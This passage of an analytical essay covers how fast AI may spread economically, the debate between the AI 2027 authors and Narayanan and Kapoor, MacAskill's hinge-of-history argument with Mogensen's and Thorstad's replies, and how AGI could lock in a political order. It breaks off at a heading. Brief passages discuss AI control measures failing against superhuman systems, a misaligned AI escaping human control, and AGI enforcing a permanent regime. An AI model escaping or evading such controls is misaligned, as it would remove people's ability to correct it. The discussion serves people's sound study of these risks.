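The slow spread of the dynamo (the electric generator) is strong evidence that a useful technology can take decades to have its main economic effect, but weaker evidence that AI will take as long. Part of that delay came from heavy equipment that was still too good to scrap, whereas most offices can reach an AI model through computers they already own. Offices would still have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and settle who is liable for mistakes. David (1990), who compared the computer with the dynamo, warned that the comparison has many limits if taken very literally.

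The figures also fit poorly with the idea that there is no critical period. For about three decades, productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to both labour and capital, grew by less than 1 percent a year. Then, between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and the improvement reached 13 of the 14 main industry groups. If AI follows the same path, a slow start would not guarantee a gradual transition later.

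### How fast people are taking up AI

Enthusiasts often point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that curious people will try a free and famous app, and that two months is too short for anyone to change how they work. Growth also slowed, and ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later.

They distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which depends on what people do with it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. The episode shows that access alone does little to spread use, but that a product change can remove an obstacle almost immediately.

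Surveys can mislead in a similar way. The American Medical Association reported that most doctors use AI, but its count included the transcription of dictated notes. Only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

On one US Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026, or about 6 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would take nearly ten more years to reach 80 percent. Electric motors' share of factory power grew by fewer than 3 points a year between 1900 and 1919. By this crude comparison, AI is spreading at least twice as fast, but a firm may count as a user of AI after automating one small task, while the factory figures measure how much of the power came from motors.

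Software is the most informative case because AI is furthest along in that profession, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) note in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. Economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised software releases. This is what we would expect from Narayanan's account of the job. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, then test, deliver and maintain it. He estimates that writing and debugging, the part AI speeds up, was only about a third of the work before AI.

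If AI made that third of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, a project would still take two-thirds as long, so an engineer could finish at most 1.5 times as many projects. The limit would rise if AI could also plan and test. Some firms are already moving in that direction. Anthropic, for example, rates Claude as leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. Such a change is easiest at an AI company, but the example suggests that a willing organisation can reorganise part of its work within months.

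### Where the two sides disagree

The best-known opposing view is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, joined Narayanan and Kapoor in a statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They use "strong AGI" to mean AI systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

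Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates one task, people will probably move to another, and some other part of the process will limit overall progress. Both sides also agree that strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal at all, because it would by definition be better than people at moving to new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would have failed or stopped being useful in such a world.

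Both sides predicted slow adoption in 2026, so the present rate of adoption cannot settle the dispute. They disagree about whether anyone can build strong AGI soon, and the central question is where its abilities would come from. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts a superintelligence that emerges in relative isolation in a research laboratory with progress that depends on repeated feedback between research and real use. For example, hospitals will limit how fast an AI improves at medicine if it can learn only by treating patients and seeing the results, but not if it can learn enough from simulations and existing records.

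The two sides also disagree about what test scores mean. Both expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks measure real work poorly, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* side agrees that there is a gap between test scores and performance in real work but thinks it is smaller, and treats some tests of AI research as important evidence that automation is near.

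Their forecasts show that even people who expect strong AGI soon are unsure when it will arrive. Each year below is a median, so the forecaster thinks strong AGI is as likely to arrive after that year as before it.

| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

All three moved their dates back by two to four years within seven months, because of new events and changes to their forecasting model. Narayanan and Kapoor offer no date, since they think detailed scenarios of this kind make sense only to people who already hold the other worldview. Different definitions of AGI can also make the disagreement look larger than it is. Narayanan agrees that AGI is already here if the term means AI with the potential to transform the economy, though he expects that potential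 to take decades to realise. Two people who agree about the technology may therefore give dates years apart because one is forecasting a weaker kind of AGI.

One of the group's shared predictions, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks doubtful. Dwarkesh Patel says models have since solved major open problems in mathematics. Whether this counts as independent scientific discovery depends on how much people helped and whether mathematics is representative of science.

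In a separate reply from the *AI 2027* side, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly or that AI progress faces strict speed limits. It also rejects their view that superintelligence is either meaningless or impossible. The remaining objections concern safety, including whether society should prepare for speculative or distant risks.

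The sharpest disagreement about safety is over alignment, which means training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations. Both sides say that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that other controls, such as limits on what a system may do, can still keep AI in check. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

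### When it pays to prepare for an unlikely event

A government can prepare for a fast transition without first deciding which side is right, just as homeowners insure against fire even though most houses never burn down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending $10 billion on preparations now would prevent $200 billion of losses in a fast transition. If the chance of a fast transition is 10 percent, the expected saving is 0.10 × $200 billion = $20 billion, twice the cost. The preparations break even at a 5 percent chance, so even someone who thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are very probably right could favour the spending.

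Some preparations would also affect a world in which AI spreads slowly. If p is the probability of a fast transition, a measure pays when:

p × (saving if fast) + (1 − p) × (saving if slow) > cost

If a measure does harm in a slow transition, its saving in that case is negative. The table compares three hypothetical measures, each of which costs $10 billion and saves $200 billion if the transition is fast.

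| Effect if the transition is slow | Lowest probability at which the measure pays |
|---|---|
| Saves $8 billion | about 1 percent |
| No effect | 5 percent |
| Loses $30 billion in benefits from AI | about 17 percent |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. The same doubt applies to estimates of the chance of a fast transition. The calculation reduces the difficulty somewhat, because a government only has to judge whether the chance is above or below the threshold, and "more than 1 percent" is much easier to defend than "12 percent".

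The estimate of how much a measure would save is often the weaker part of the case for it. If a $10 billion measure would prevent $20 billion of losses in a fast transition and none in a slow one, it is worth its cost only if the chance of a fast transition is at least 50 percent. Almost any expense can be justified by imagining a large enough disaster, so the case for a measure has to include evidence that it would reduce the damage. If clear signs of a fast transition would appear early enough, a government could wait and spend the money then, so spending early makes most sense for things that take years to build.

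### Resilience and restriction

Slow diffusion offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because a criminal can use a new capability immediately, without reorganising a company. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he thinks its risks could justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may sell.

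Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, reply that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. For cyberattacks, this includes using AI to find weaknesses in the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do. For biological attacks, it includes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures also help against attackers who do not use AI, so they resemble the first row of the table.

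Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is automated software that searches programs for security flaws. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years and anyone can download them, yet they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. The early internet is a less reassuring precedent, since for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the AI transition to be smooth by default either.

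Restricting who may build or release powerful AI is more like the last row, because it holds back useful products as well as dangerous ones. The spread of nuclear weapons was easier to limit because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, a government would have to license new models and restrict open ones, and it might need more powers each time the technology advanced.

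If rivals catch up within months, restriction also prevents less harm. If the measure in the last row saved only $20 billion in a fast transition instead of $200 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a fast transition were above 80 percent. But a delay of a few months is worth more when defenders use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard US limits on chip exports as a modest intervention.

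Resilience measures such as secure hospitals and DNA screening would help against human attackers, but they might do little to stop a superhuman system that escapes human control, which is the greatest worry in *AI 2027*. Someone who takes that danger seriously has a reason to consider restrictions, even though their drawbacks are greater if AI spreads slowly.

The joint statement lists measures that both sides support. Developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test AI systems during and after training, and the law should protect whistleblowers. Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow the industry and should watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a similar case for "optionality", which means building government capacity that would be useful in many different scenarios.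 It assumes that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, that it is deeply uncertain what such AI would be like, and that some government oversight will inevitably be needed for a technology so important to national security.

These measures are still hard to carry out, despite the agreement on them. Building resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company alone. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government, even on transparency and auditing. They blame decades of accumulated procedures and veto points, which would slow the response to a gradual transition as well as a fast one.

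## Whether this is the most important time in history

The dispute about speed does not settle how important the period is, because a transition that takes fifty years could still matter more than anything before or after it. Long before large language models existed, Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he called this period "the hinge of history". He argued that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, he thought, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could then spread through the galaxy.

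Parfit asserted in his books that this is the most important time in history, but he didn't defend the claim. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) finds one argument for it in a talk Parfit gave in Oxford in 2015. Parfit argued that a large asteroid could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, so the danger will ease once people have settled others. MacAskill also describes two broader worldviews that could support the claim.

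Two worldviews suggest that this may be the most important time in history. Both are longtermist, giving great weight to the far future because most of what is valuable probably lies there. The first is Carl Sagan's time of perils, a period of unusually high extinction risk that will end within a few centuries as wisdom catches up with technology or people spread to other planets. The second is value lock-in, the view that a coming invention will let the people or machines in control at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. William MacAskill associates this view with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk who expect superintelligence to be that invention.

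### Spending now or investing for later

"Most important" is vague, so MacAskill replaces it with "influentialness", the expected good that someone can do by directly spending a unit of resources at a given time. Expected good is the average of the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is.

He chose this definition because he wanted to know when people who care about the far future should spend their money. At a real return of 5 percent a year, an investment grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return exceeds the growth rate of the world economy by one percentage point, the investment's share of that economy also grows about sevenfold over the same period. A donor who cares equally about all generations therefore has a strong reason to wait, unless today's opportunities are far better than later ones. Investment here includes recruiting people who share the donor's aims.

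Influence depends on knowledge as much as opportunity. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it. That moment was pivotal but not influential in his sense, because the hunter-gatherer could not have used resources to bring about the better outcome. The same reasoning favours passing money to people who know more. If a donor has a 60 percent chance of choosing the right project and a successor would have an 80 percent chance, the donor should be willing to give up as much as a fifth of the project's value to let the successor choose.

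MacAskill tests the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. This is a stronger claim than Parfit's, which covered the next few centuries. MacAskill narrows the period to the present because a donor who expects the decisive moment to come in 2300 should still save their money for later.

### The odds against being at the hinge

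MacAskill's first argument concerns the claim's prior probability, meaning how likely it is before anyone considers the specific evidence. He uses Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, that people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone in the relevant group. If m out of n people have some property, each person's prior probability of having it is m/n. For example, a Scot who knows nothing about her own sense of humour should put her chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland at 100 in 5.4 million.

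Applied to the whole human future, the calculation runs as follows:

- Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. With only a billion people per century, 10^16 people are still to come.
- The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars. If people settled 0.1 percent of them, with as many inhabitants at each as on Earth, the total would be 10^8 × 10^16 = 10^24, or a trillion trillion people.
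- The prior probability of being among the million most influential is then 10^6 ÷ 10^24 = 10^−18, or one in a million trillion.

MacAskill compares this to dealing a royal flush three times in a row from a well-shuffled pack.

Long odds alone do not refute a claim. Any particular order of 52 shuffled cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet people are right to believe the order they see on the table. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is more like finding all the cards in perfect sequence, which would make anyone suspect that nobody had shuffled the pack. People who conclude that they live at the hinge of history should likewise suspect a mistake in their reasoning. People notice the events around them more easily than events a thousand years away, and those who want more action against extinction have a motive to overstate the danger. The Qin philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to conquer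 the rival Chinese states because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, so the moment mattered, but few people today would call it the most important in history.

MacAskill also asks how much evidence it would take to overcome the prior. A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Even if only a hundred trillion people are to come, the prior is 1 in 100 million, and raising it to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for a significant result, provides a factor of about 3. It would therefore take about fifteen independent trials, all supporting the claim, whereas the case for the hinge consists of informal arguments about events that have not happened yet.

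The strength of this argument depends on its prior. Ord has proposed a different prior, under which early people are more likely to be influential. MacAskill rejects it partly because it would have predicted that the most influential people were very probably already dead. Mogensen's objection is harder to dismiss, because he keeps the self-sampling assumption and corrects how MacAskill applies it.

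### What changes if humanity might die out soon

Mogensen (2022) argues in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the period decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that civilisation will last and fill the galaxy. Anyone who knew MacAskill's version to be true would have no reason to work on preventing extinction.

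Mogensen suggests a repair. The claim should require only that the *expected* future population is astronomical, which is compatible with a serious risk of extinction in the near future. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If N is known to equal n, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/n. Since nobody knows N, the prior has to average this chance over every possible value:

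Pr(among the million most influential) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

E stands for the expectation, or probability-weighted average. E(1/N) is the average of 1/N across the possible population sizes. When a small population is reasonably likely, it can be much larger than 1/E(N), which is 1 divided by the average population.

In Mogensen's example, there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. Suppose that in the other 90 percent of cases a trillion trillion people follow. N is then either 7,700 or 10^18, and the two calculations give:

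- 1/E(N) = 1 ÷ (0.1 × 7,700 + 0.9 × 10^18), or about 1.1 × 10^−18.
- E(1/N) = 0.1 × 1/7,700 + 0.9 × 10^−18, or about 1 in 77,000.

The correct prior probability that this is the most important time in history is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's. Nearly all of it comes from the 10 percent chance of a small population, so the prior is at least 1 in 77,000 whatever happens in the other cases. Making the claim reasonably likely therefore takes correspondingly less evidence.

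| Assumption | Prior probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion trillion people to come | 1 in a million trillion | about 10^17 |
| A hundred trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million | about 10 million |
| A 10 percent chance that this generation is the last | at least 1 in 77,000 | at most about 8,600 |

A factor of 8,600 is still far above 100, the level statisticians conventionally call decisive, but it is now small enough that an argument could conceivably provide that much evidence.

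The correction helps less than it appears to, because almost all of the added probability comes from the case in which humanity soon dies out. In that case, being among the million most influential people means only being in the top million of 7.7 billion. If humanity survives and fills the galaxy, the odds are still one in a million trillion. MacAskill thinks Parfit would have accepted the claim that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, people alive now are among the most influential ever. Mogensen's mathematics does not defend that claim against MacAskill's objection, so anyone who expects decisions made now to shape a very long human future still has to answer it.

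### Whether influence keeps rising

MacAskill's other argument is based on history rather than priors. People have become more influential over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so later generations, to whom today's donors could pass their money, will probably be even more influential.

A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They did not know that asteroids or supervolcanoes threatened humanity, and could have done nothing about them. Their moral beliefs were a bigger obstacle to doing good, since educated Europeans regarded slavery as natural and thought that women and people of other races and religions mattered less. Someone living today would prefer that this person had saved their money rather than spent it on the good causes of 1600. MacAskill thinks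 the same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970. For example, the ethics of creating future people became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book.

Much is still unknown, including how large a disaster civilisation could recover from and how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. If people a few centuries from now have settled such questions, they may find today's priorities as misguided as those of 1600 seem now.

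Mogensen finds it surprising that influence could rise over time, since everything people do today depends on what people did in 1600, and not the reverse. MacAskill can say that influence has risen only because he counts direct expenditure and leaves out investment, and Mogensen argues that he never makes the distinction clear. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of altruists as investment. Yet he suggests that people in 1600 might have been influential by founding a religious institution that spread lasting values, which implies that this counts as direct expenditure.

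If investment meant any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, which is one natural definition, it would include preventing extinction for the sake of future generations. Longtermists would then have nothing to compare investment with.

Mogensen also points out that the trend in direct spending does not by itself favour waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of money spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 100 today, and that investing it would have done just as much good in 1600 and would do just as much today. Direct spending has become 100 times as effective, but a donor today gains nothing by investing instead. The donor needs to know how spending compares with investing now, whereas MacAskill compares how much good people could do directly at different times.

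The growth of knowledge is still a good reason to expect people to make better decisions later, provided they are able to make them. Extinction or a permanent dictatorship could prevent later generations from using that knowledge. MacAskill accounts for that risk separately by discounting the future, so in his framework it can be right to spend now even if a later time would be more influential.

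### A single planet and a burst of growth

MacAskill gives two arguments against his own conclusion and calls both fairly strong. Humanity lives on a single planet, where one catastrophe could reach everyone. Each person also has a much larger share of total resources than they would in a civilisation spread across many stars, and can send a message to almost anyone nearly instantly, whereas a message to the nearest other solar system would take about four years.

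He thinks this should substantially raise the probability of the hinge claim, but he sees limits to the argument. The chance of a major asteroid collision is about one in 100 million a year, and specialists have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide. Those who study extinction worry most about hostile superintelligence, and a colony on another planet would offer little protection against it. Humanity may also stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, in which case the argument would apply to that whole period and not specifically to this century.

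The argument he considers strongest is based on economic growth, and the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky has since developed it more fully. The world economy grows by around 3.5 percent a year. Even if it grew by only 2 percent a year, after 10,000 years it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth near the present rate must be limited to a brief period in history. If humanity's fate depends on a few technologies, people are most likely to discover them while technology is advancing unusually fast.

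MacAskill reasons that anyone who gives this a 10 percent chance of being right should give at least a 10 percent chance to the most influential time falling within the present 10,000 years or so. But that span contains a hundred centuries, so spreading the 10 percent evenly gives this century only 0.1 percent. Rapid change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which reduces what a patient donor can achieve.

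### What MacAskill has said since about AI

By 2025 MacAskill had become much more sympathetic to the idea that the present is special. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he contrasted two ways of forecasting. The "outside view" relies on base rates and long-run trends, as his case against the hinge of history did. The "inside view" looks at the mechanism behind a particular development. He had informally compared the two for years, and he thought that some people he knew who used the inside view had consistently made better forecasts about COVID-19 and its vaccines, solar power and the progress of AI.

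He also said that the evidence about AI had changed radically, because models now performed well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability most relevant to an intelligence explosion. His most specific argument was that companies were taking AI from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which could happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring an unusually large share of the progress towards AGI.

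MacAskill regretted not testing the two kinds of forecasting more formally, and he acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, do not share many of his views. His successful examples are also forecasts that people could check within a few years. They show that people who understand exponential growth can predict a pandemic, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone can compare this decade with the year 5000. The argument about investment is sound, and METR's later finding of faster progress at Anthropic adds to the evidence for it, but it shows only that the coming years are special for AI. For these to be the most influential years ever, AI would also have to settle something that later generations could not change.

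### Why high risk alone does not make the period decisive

It seems obvious that the more danger humanity is in, the more important it must be to reduce that danger. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that this is often false. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, begins with a simple model by Ord in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

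v × (1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent.

Suppose people cut the risk for this century alone from 20 to 10 percent. The chance of survival rises by 0.1. Surviving is worth v for this century plus 4v for the expected future after it, so the gain is 0.1 × 5v = 0.5v. If the risk had been 2 percent and people halved it to 1 percent, the chance of survival would rise by 0.01, but surviving would be worth 50v, so the gain would again be 0.5v. In this model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life however high the risk was, and removing it entirely is worth one century. If people instead cut the risk by a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, the gain is ten times as large at 2 percent as at 20 percent.

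Half a century of everyone's lives is still worth a great deal, and Thorstad accepts that some efforts to prevent extinction may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive now. He denies only that the value of these efforts must be astronomical, because if high risk continues, humanity will probably go extinct in a later century anyway, so preventing extinction this century does not secure a long future.

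Reducing this century's risk becomes enormously valuable if the risk is high now and soon falls, as in the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, depending on how long the dangerous period lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Two dangerous centuries | Ten | Fifty |
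|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1 percent | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01 percent | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

His analogy is a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

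Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall sharply. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains in enough detail how wisdom would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which richer societies spend more on safety, until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the greatest threats come from technology, and that safety research can also create risks. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with a total risk of one in six.

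Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could itself end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk, saying the question is too complicated for the paper. This is a large omission because, according to MacAskill, misaligned superintelligence accounts for almost two-thirds of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk.

One reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, focuses on AI. Nuclear war is a risk every year for as long as the weapons exist. The arrival of superintelligence may instead be a danger that humanity faces only once, in which case a constant risk is the wrong model. Under Thorstad's own formula, if the 20 percent risk applies to this century alone and then drops to 0.1 percent, the same one-tenth cut in risk is worth about 20v.

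The reply also objects to treating the level of risk as known. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, which leaves humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true figure is at least ten times lower. At 0.01 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting that long. Someone who finds the two estimates equally credible should put the chance at about 18 percent, the average of the two survival chances. The essay also gives a 5 to 10 percent chance that something, such as a benign superintelligence, will secure humanity's survival for good. A reader asked why the figure was not 0.5 or 50 percent, and the author answered that it was a subjective judgement.

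One commenter on Thorstad's online essay *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that a temporary peak in risk is not especially strange. Risk cannot have been 20 percent per century throughout the past, or humanity would not be here. If it has recently jumped, both its staying high and its falling again need an explanation. Another commenter replied that risk might also drift or oscillate, and that a *short* peak followed by *very* low risk is only one of many possible patterns. The first commenter conceded part of the point.

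Thorstad has shown that high risk alone does not imply enormous importance, a point MacAskill also makes in his chapter. Thorstad has not shown that the risk will stay high. For AI, that depends on whether a society that survives the arrival of superintelligence becomes safer afterwards or faces the same danger again each time someone builds a new system.

### What bears on the claim that the period has no precedent

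Most of these disputes are about the future, so they don't affect the weaker claim that humanity has never faced a transition like this one. The trillion trillion people in MacAskill's calculation have not been born, so they have no bearing on whether a similar transition has already happened. Thorstad's question about later risk doesn't matter here either, because if the danger of extinction is higher now than ever before, that is new even if it never falls again.

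A version of the prior argument applies to the past. Mogensen notes that at least 100 billion people have lived, so before looking at any evidence, someone alive today has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the million most influential so far. But we have evidence about the past, and MacAskill himself concludes that the present is more influential than any earlier time. His argument that influence keeps rising counts against the hinge claim, but it supports the claim that the present is unprecedented.

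He thinks the present is unusual because growth is fast and humanity lives on a single planet. Every earlier generation also lived on a single planet, so only fast growth helps to distinguish the present from earlier history. But growth has been fast for about 250 years, which makes the whole industrial era unusual, not just the age of AI.

Li Si's mistake is relevant to both claims, because people who overrate their own time will overrate it against the past as well as the future. Testing the claim that AI brings something new therefore requires comparing it with particular earlier transitions, including how fast they happened and how much they changed.

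## Decisions that cannot be undone and agents more capable than people

Societies have usually learned to handle new technologies by making mistakes and correcting them. For example, governments agreed to phase out CFCs once scientists understood that they damaged the ozone layer. This method works only if people notice the damage while they still have the time and power to act. Fast change leaves less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that institutions tend to learn by trial and error over human lifetimes, which is too slow if a century of technology arrives in a decade. An irreversible decision removes the power to act, however much time there is.

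Suppose a society makes a hundred risky decisions, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster. If it can recover from a disaster, it should expect about one, and can learn from it. If a single disaster would end its ability to correct anything, its chance of getting through all hundred decisions is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and it would have no chance to apply what it learned from a disaster.

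A large enough shock can change many choices that seem permanent. American railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory sped up the adoption of a single standard, as Jedlička notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). The claim about AI is stronger because it concerns arrangements that no later shock would change.

### How AI could make a political order permanent

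In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in by what people could predict. A feature of society becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. MacAskill builds on their work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the very long run. He imagines a single power that dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants to keep one constitution in force forever. It could proceed as follows:

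1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for example by making every police and military robot obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that do not.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that later versions, which learn as they work, still have the same goal.

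MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A country could do the same within its own borders without ruling the world. Two countries could also enforce a treaty this way, if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

Past regimes ended for reasons that advanced technology might remove.

| What has changed or ended past regimes | How technology might remove it |
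|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital copies of a ruler, or treatments that stop ageing |
| New generations have different values | Designers choose the preferences of AI systems, which may make up most of the population |
| People change their minds | People edit their own beliefs so that no evidence can shake them |
| Subjects rebel | Surveillance and loyal robot police |
| Inventions and natural disasters upset plans | Better forecasting, and eventually few major inventions left to make |
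| Foreign rivals intervene | One dominant power, or weapons that make defence far easier than attack |

Most of these technologies do not exist yet, but a ruler would not need them all at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can probably hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

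Suppose such a government has a 10 percent chance of falling in each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before. Ten periods last 10 + 20 + 40 + … + 5,120 = 10,230 years, and the chance of surviving them all is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. A regime with an imperfect hold on power could last longer than recorded history, although it would almost certainly fall in the end. To have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, its risk of falling would have to shrink each period. If the risk halved each period, from 10 percent to 5, 2.5 and so on, the regime's chance of never falling would be about 81 percent.

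These results depend heavily on the doubling. A government with a steady 1 percent chance of falling each year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

MacAskill thinks lock-in is reasonably likely, though he is not confident it will happen. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future might be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a loss of power to AI. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) is more cautious about one route to lock-in, in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, he calls this a tail risk, meaning it is severe but unlikely, and he also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

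### Why permanence might fail

Rulers have often expected their arrangements to last forever. The first emperor of Qin planned for ten thousand generations of successors, but his dynasty fell about 15 years after it unified China. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, which Elizabeth I outlawed a few years later. MacAskill uses Mary as evidence that rulers commonly try to entrench their values, but her case also shows how quickly a successor can undo the attempt.

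Destruction has been easier to make permanent. The crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

MacAskill answers the historical objection by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that a long period of turbulence can end, but it gives no reason to think that this one is ending. That depends on whether AI would remove the causes of change listed in the table.

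Competition is a more serious obstacle, because a government that freezes its laws may fall behind rivals that keep experimenting. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill replies that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one, or that defence could become so much easier than attack that no country could dislodge another. He acknowledges that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage. His argument about leads also assumes that AI progress accelerates rapidly. If, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, competitors stay within months of one another and new capabilities spread slowly, a country would find it much harder to gain lasting control over the rest.

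The AGI's values might also drift. Reloading the original version would reveal changes in later ones, but the original would have no information about the centuries in between. Engineers would have to teach it that history, which might alter its judgement.

The scheme also assumes that developers can reliably give an AI a goal, which they cannot yet do. This inability makes permanent dictatorship through AI less likely, but it also raises the chance that an AI will act against everyone's wishes, including the dictator's.

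### Machines that plan

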